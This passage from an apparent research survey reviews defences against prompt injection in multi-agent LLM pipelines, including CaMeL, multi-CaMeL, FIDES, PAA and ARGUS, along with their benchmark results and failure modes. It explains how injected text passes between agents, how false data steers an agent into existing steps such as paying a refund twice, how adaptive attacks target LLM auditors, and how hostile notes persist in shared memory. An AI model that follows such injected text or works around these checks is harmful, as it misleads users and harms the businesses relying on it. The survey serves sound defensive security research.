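CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, separates the plan from the data more strictly. One model is given only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task before the agent reads any outside text. A second, isolated model handles that text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can refuse a tool call that breaks a policy. If a single agent did the company's job, its program would fetch the page, have the isolated model summarise it, and email the summary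 to a fixed list. A hostile page could alter the summary but could not add a second email.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The loss is larger on harder tasks, as CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn shows. Programs written in advance have to cover everything that might happen during a task. Wang and colleagues found that full plans made at the start matched the clean runs only 10 to 16 per cent of the time, whereas predictions of the next step matched them 59 to 72 per cent of the time. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extended the design to agents that operate a screen. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

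CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can fail when agents call one another. Suppose A and B each run CaMeL, and A sends its summary of the page straight to B. A has handled the page as data throughout, but B's planner treats A's message as its user's request, so untrusted text from the page can now influence B's program. The paper proved that some request will produce this failure in any system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool, if agents can freely pass on what their tools return. An investigator who checked A and B separately would find no fault in either, because both followed their rules.

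The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One part holds agent A's instruction to agent B, such as to email the attached summary. The other holds the summary itself, which B's planner never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9 per cent of the time with no protection, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against ordinary CaMeL had passed between agents in the way described above. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed most to the 12.9 per cent average, while none of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5, even without protection.

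On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect more capable models to handle the restrictions better. In the company's pipeline, the shared memory would have to keep instructions and data apart in the same way, or the pipeline would no longer treat the note as data once it was stored.

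### False facts inside permitted actions

Neither design ensures that untrusted text is accurate. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the isolated model return an empty summary, which FIDES then sends to the right person. B could likewise send a report full of invented prices to the usual list without breaking any rule. A policy could require the body of the email to be trusted as well, but then B could never report anything it learned from the web.

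An attacker can also use false text to determine which of the plan's existing steps run. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, because the attacker adds nothing to the plan. It can still be expensive. If a shop's program had a step for reissuing failed refunds, a false claim that a refund had failed could make the shop pay it twice.

PAA was designed with such claims in mind. It can block an action when the record contradicts the claim behind it, but Liu and colleagues concede that a false claim presented as data will get through if nothing visible contradicts it.

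### When the auditor reads the hostile text

An auditor built on a language model has to read the text it is judging, so that text may manipulate it too. Liu and colleagues assume that nobody attacks the auditor. They acknowledge that hostile text could cause PAA to miss an attack or block harmless work, but they have not measured either effect.

Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS against people who knew its full design and had seen how it judged each attack. The attacks' overall success rate rose only from 3.8 to 5.9 per cent, but the rate for attacks passed from one agent to another, which matter most in a pipeline, rose from 2.5 to 15.0 per cent. Neither text aimed at ActGuard's verifier nor repeating the injection many times raised the success rate, although the agent completed fewer tasks under heavy repetition. In both cases the developers were testing their own defence.

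Unlike a language model, ordinary code doesn't follow instructions in the text it processes, so the interpreter in CaMeL and the label checks in FIDES should be harder to attack, but there is little direct evidence of this so far. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and inputs. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6 per cent. They used one small model and one handwritten attack, and describe the result as consistent with such checks being harder to beat, not as proof.

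These designs also rely on text being labelled correctly when it first arrives. If a user pastes in a stranger's message, most of these designs will label it as the user's own. Narisetty and colleagues say that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. A check can also be in the wrong place, as when a defence monitors one channel but the text arrives by another. In their tests, Costa and colleagues treated answers to the user as harmless and applied policies only to tool calls. Preventing a leak like EchoLeak's would require checking the answers as well.

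### What a blocked action leaves behind

Suppose that PAA blocks B's harmful email. The stranger's instruction is still in the shared memory, and B will read it again before the next report. If PAA had an independent 86.1 per cent chance of catching each attempt, the chance that at least one of five emails got through would be

1 − 0.861⁵ = 53 per cent.

The attempts wouldn't really be independent, since the same auditor would probably judge the same note similarly each time. It might catch all five or miss all five. Either way, B can't finish its work safely until someone finds and removes the note.

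Information-flow control offers some help because its labels can record more than whether data is trusted. In one version that Costa and colleagues describe, a label lists everyone who could have written a piece of data, and combining two pieces joins their lists. If the shared memory kept such labels, the blocked email would arrive with a list of possible authors, including whoever wrote the hostile page. If the list covered only one page, the company would immediately know which page was responsible. If A had summarised twenty competitors' pages into a single note, the list would have at least twenty names, and someone would still have to work out which page was responsible.
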